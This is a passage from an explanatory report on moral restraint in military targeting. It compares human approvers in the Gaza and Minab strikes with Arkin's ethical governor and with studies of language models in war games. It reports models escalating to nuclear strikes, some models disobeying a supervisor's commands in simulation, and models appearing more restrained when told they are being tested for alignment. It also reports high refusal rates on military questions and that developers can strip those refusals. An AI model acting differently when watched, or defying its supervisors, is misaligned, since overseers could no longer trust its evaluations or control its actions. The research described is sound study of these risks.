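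### Where an approver could have stopped the attacks

Several people in each chain could in principle have said no. They would have needed different things to do it.

| Point in the process | Who could have stopped it | What that person would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza: adopting Lavender's list | The commander who knew of the 10% error rate | Willingness to require a check of the intelligence on every name |
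| Gaza: approving a name | The intelligence officer | The underlying intelligence, time to read it and support for rejections |
| Gaza: approving a strike on a home | The officer who weighed the civilian deaths | A current count of the people inside, and a lower limit or the will to refuse a permitted strike |
| Minab: reviews from 2019 onwards | The analyst or a later reviewer | A way to correct the target database |
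| Minab: planning the first day | The commanders who received the warnings | Staff to check old entries and willingness to postpone the rest |
| Minab: the last 24 to 48 hours | The final reviewer | A recent image beside an old one, or a public map or listing |
| Minab: the launch | The crew firing the missiles | Word from somebody else that the target was a school |

The crew who launched the missiles probably had the least chance of anyone to find a reason to stop. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that planners have prepared, and the people who fire it do not see the building. Even a live view does not guarantee that a crew will find such a reason, as the strike on the convoy in Uruzgan showed. Requiring one more person to approve the launch would not have given that person a reason to refuse.

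The two wars gave approvers different opportunities for moral restraint. An Israeli officer who approved a strike on a family home knew that relatives might be inside. The officer could have refused on moral grounds without any new information, but that would have meant refusing something the army permitted, and a colleague could have approved the strike instead. At Minab, there is no evidence that any approver knew about the school. Without that knowledge, an aversion to killing children could not have prevented the strike unless somebody checked the target first. The commanders who bypassed the warnings were in between, because they had been told that they did not know enough, even though they did not know that they were about to kill children.

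They would have lost relatively little by holding back. The Patriot crews in Iraq had about a minute before a supposed missile arrived. But the Minab compound was a fixed site that had been in American files for more than a decade, and Central Command could have struck it a few days later, after someone had looked at a new photograph.

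## Whether machines lack restraint: built-in rules, refusals and war games

Engineers can program a weapon to hold fire, and AI companies train language models to decline some requests. If such a rule works, it protects civilians as well as a soldier's conscience would. Yet the case for a human operator usually assumes that the machine would attack without one.

### Arkin's case for robots without fear

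In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure who is in front of it. Engineers can leave out the fear and anger that lead some soldiers to commit crimes. A robot could also have better sensors than a person and combine more reports before firing. Arkin thinks it could avoid the scenario fulfilment that apparently misled the crew of the *Vincennes*. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some of them.

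Some of these advantages don't require removing the operator, since drone crews are already out of danger. Programmers can also build their own mistaken expectations into a machine, as happened when the Patriot computer classified a British jet as a missile because its criteria were too broad.

To show how much room there is for improvement, Arkin cites a US Army survey from August to October 2006, in which 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq anonymously answered questions about their mental health and their treatment of noncombatants. About 10% admitted to mistreating noncombatants, either by hitting or kicking someone or by damaging property when it was not necessary. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to obtain important information.

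| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

Angry troops were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants, which supports Arkin's point about emotion. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official with a more reassuring conclusion, that troops who had such thoughts "did not act on them". That is hard to reconcile with the tenth of troops who said they had mistreated somebody or damaged property.

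The survey shows that many soldiers cannot be relied on to restrain each other. But its measure of mistreatment covered hitting people and damaging property, so it provides no rate of unlawful killing, and it did not compare the troops with robots.

Arkin also relies on Marshall's claim that only 15% of soldiers fired. He says the figure came from interviews with 400 men, although Marshall claimed to have interviewed about 400 companies. Arkin lists the low figure among soldiers' failings, as a lack of "offensive spirit". But if Marshall had been right, replacing soldiers with robots would greatly increase the number of enemy fighters killed. Those killings might be lawful, but the replacement would remove the reluctance to kill that defenders of human control want to keep.

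### How the ethical governor decides

Arkin and two colleagues built part of such a robot in a computer simulation, with funding from the US Army. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes attacks and the weapons. Once somebody has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, the governor checks each proposal in four steps.

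1. **Identification.** The system must be certain enough of what the target is. Commanders set the threshold before the mission, and a drone that falls short of it can move to get a better look.
2. **Prohibitions.** The governor compares the attack with every active ban, such as those on hitting hospitals or leaving the mission area. A single match blocks the attack, and the governor tells the operator which rule applied.
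3. **Obligation.** At least one rule for the mission must require the attack. If none does, the drone holds fire even though nothing forbids it to shoot.
4. **Estimated harm.** The governor searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. If even the best option would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

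The prototype ranked targets from 1 to 5 in importance and set a hypothetical limit on harm to civilians or their property for each rank. It allowed no harm at rank 1, low harm at 2, medium harm at 3 and 4, and high harm only at 5.

In one test, a simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the zone where it was allowed to attack. The control software proposed a strike, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another test, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment block and a taxi. The mission required attacks on convoys, so the governor looked for a place to drop a 500-pound bomb. It rejected positions that would damage either building and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi.

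This gives the governor one clear advantage over a distracted supervisor on the loop, because the drone does nothing without positive permission.

### What the rules depend on

Both tests gave the governor a correct description of the scene. The designers called accurate identification a major assumption of their work, and Arkin lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining". Better cameras alone would not solve this, because a fighter may wear no uniform, and the same man becomes a protected person once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. A ban on attacking schools would not have saved the school at Minab if the governor had relied on a database that listed the building as part of a naval base.

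The fourth step raises a different difficulty, because the laws of war supply no common unit for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Somebody has to decide how important a junior fighter is and how many bystanders may be killed to kill him. Israeli commanders who let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians for such a target could have entered that limit into a governor. The governor would have been more reliable than a tired officer at blocking an attack expected to kill 21, but it would also have approved strike after strike expected to kill 20, including any that an officer might have thought wrong.

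Arkin's approach therefore works best when the rules are clear and the facts are known. It could keep a machine from shooting prisoners if the machine recognised that they had surrendered, whereas a policeman at Józefów who knew exactly who the victims were might still shoot. It adds much less when the operator's main job is to work out the facts.

### Experts and language models in the same crisis

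Inspectors can read a governor's rules, but a language model acquires its restraint in training, so researchers have to infer it from what the model does. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made one of the few direct comparisons with people in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave the same fictional crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The players advised an American president during a 2026 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait between many small Chinese militia vessels and an American carrier group. They first chose rules for opening fire and for using a new AI weapon. Whatever they recommended, they then learned that the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese, and they had to decide how to respond. The two moves included 21 possible actions in total, from diplomacy to invasion. The researchers ran 80 games for each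 model setting, and in each game the model wrote both the discussion and the decisions of a team of six.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were less like people. In the first move, all three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to use the AI weapon for automated targeting, which could make the crisis worse. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the study as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. That summary is too simple, because the models were more restrained about firing first.

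The models' restraint also depended on their instructions. When the briefing included the president's three priorities, GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire at Chinese vessels and GPT-4 was less likely to hold fire. The priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, and the models may simply have followed that order.

Lamparth and colleagues told the models to imitate a team of people accurately, so the results show how well the models predicted experts as much as what the models themselves would advise. The models were not very good at imitating individuals. Teams described as pacifists behaved much like teams described as "aggressive sociopaths", and the players in the simulated discussions rarely disagreed. The simulation had no equivalent of the real pacifist who might be the only person on a national security team to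 object.

### Nuclear crises between models

Earlier research had suggested that models escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a war game in which eight simulated nations responded to one another for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, lists the models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an untuned version of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all now long out of date.

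Payne, a professor at King's College London, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender through conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. The game simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more violent one.

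Each model played 12 games against the others and both sides of one game against itself, so it had 14 chances to cross each threshold. The table converts Payne's percentages into counts.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1, by choice |
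| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both after simulated accidents |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against forces in the field, in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. The announcement from King's College London gives the same percentage, but for crises in which the models threatened nuclear strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

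GPT-5.2 showed much less restraint in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne thinks training gave the model a high threshold for violence that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, and outsiders cannot examine how OpenAI trained the model. Even under pressure, GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets, and it never deliberately chose all-out war.

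No people played Payne's game, so it cannot show that models are less restrained than humans. American officials in Cold War games were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but their scenarios were different from Payne's. Payne also gave the models a contest to win and characters to play, including a risk-taking leader, so a model that launched a strike may have been playing its role well.

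In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, for single decisions in 151 written scenarios, half of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% of responses depending on the model.

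Part of the gap between the two studies arises because each game gives a model repeated chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). GPT-5.2 used them in 64% of its games, so repeated chances explain only some of the difference. An opponent who keeps escalating, a deadline and an assigned character may account for the rest.

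Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times. A model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States, though countries with different nuclear doctrines might reasonably get different advice. This test had no human comparison group either, and experts might also have changed their answers if asked five times.

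Newer models have replaced all the ones in Payne's tournament. Nobody appears to have published a comparable war game with the models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

### What a game without deaths leaves out

People in a war game know that nobody will die. They may use force more readily than in a real crisis, or more cautiously if their colleagues and superiors are watching. Either way, the game does little to test their moral restraint, because there is no victim. Lamparth and colleagues note that when the American military once tried replacing human players with computer models, the games became more "rational" but also involved more nuclear use. So people may bring some of their scruples into a game, but nobody can tell from the game how much stronger those scruples would be in a war.

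For a language model, a game differs from a war in the information the model receives. In principle, games should therefore be a better guide to how models would act in war than to how people would, because researchers can give a model exactly the text that a command post would send it. But small changes in that text can greatly affect what the model does.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The forecasts they received varied in five ways, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half of the runs began with an extra sentence that told the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, the average score fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's score dropped, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two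 of the newest in the study.

The extra sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the models' scores. That factor was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths for 12 of them with it. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, with no clear increase in the weight they gave to civilian deaths. Telling a model that it is being tested could therefore make it look more restrained than it would be in use.

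Presenting a decision as a game may make models less likely to refuse it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, declined to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. War games may therefore miss refusals that a direct question would prompt. Announced safety tests may instead exaggerate caution, so no single correction would fix both problems.

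### Targeting and refusals

Most mistakes in earlier wars were about whom to attack rather than whether to start a nuclear war. Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests language models' restraint in choosing targets. The models command forces over several turns of a simulated conflict. The paper measures how often they attack civilian targets, how often they attack targets with both civilian and military uses, and the average and highest numbers of civilian casualties they accept.

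A model that usually avoids harm but once accepts 200 deaths could have a reassuring average despite its alarming maximum. Drinkall found enough variation between models to conclude that choosing one amounts to choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. An army could score its own officers on the same four measures and compare them with the models, which would be much more useful than asking whether machines in general lack compassion.

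The models do better on questions about the law than these choices suggest. On *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of questions about military law and rules of engagement, the best of 20 models averaged 95.4% and the weakest 81.1%. But a model can answer a question about civilians correctly and later choose a civilian target, just as a soldier can pass an exam on the laws of war and then break them.

No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions on that test. The refusals tended to be on serious subjects, such as when troops may open fire or how to handle prisoners. Not all of them should count as restraint, because an officer who asks whether the rules permit an attack and gets no answer may go ahead without learning that they forbid it.

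Models refused other military questions far more often. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates as high as 98.2% on questions written by US Army veterans. It also reports that developers can remove most of a model's refusals with little loss of ability.

Models may also fail to hold back when told to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which some disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes. A rule outside the model, like Arkin's governor, could block such a strike even if the model's training failed to prevent it.

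### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A machine's restraint depends on whoever controls it, because the developer can retrain a model and the customer can choose another one. These two kinds of control came into conflict in 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over how the military could use the company's model, Claude.

Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that Anthropic was willing to let Claude help the United States fight wars, but not to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. A $200 million contract collapsed, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company and told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with it.

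On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government, finding that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But the ruling did not oblige the military to accept Anthropic's limits. The Pentagon could still decide that those limits made Claude unsuitable and buy from another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

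Anthropic lost a separate, narrower case in Washington. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that on 25 September the court ruled, by two votes to one, that the defense secretary had acted within a federal law on supply-chain security. Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

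The restraint in this dispute came from people at a company, whose refusal covered every copy of their model. Their refusal is little evidence of what Claude itself would have done if the military had connected it to a weapon. The limit on autonomous weapons also did not rule out all use in targeting, and the military was already using Claude inside Maven during the war with Iran.

Anthropic's position was in some ways like that of Xu Qinxian, the general who would not lead his troops into Beijing. It could refuse to take part, but the government could look for someone more willing. A supplier may be harder to replace than an officer, because few companies can build the most capable models. If all of them set the same limit, the Pentagon would have to accept it, force them to drop it or use a weaker model. But if one company drops the limit, the others may lose the contract and achieve little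 else by refusing.

The same control could also make machines stricter. A legislature could require certain prohibitions in every weapon, and inspectors could test whether they worked, which they cannot do with a soldier's conscience. Arkin's prototype had a small version of this protection. It stored the laws of war separately from the rules for each mission, and changing those laws required special permission with two keys. A single commander would be unable to delete the ban on attacking hospitals, though two people could still agree to do it.
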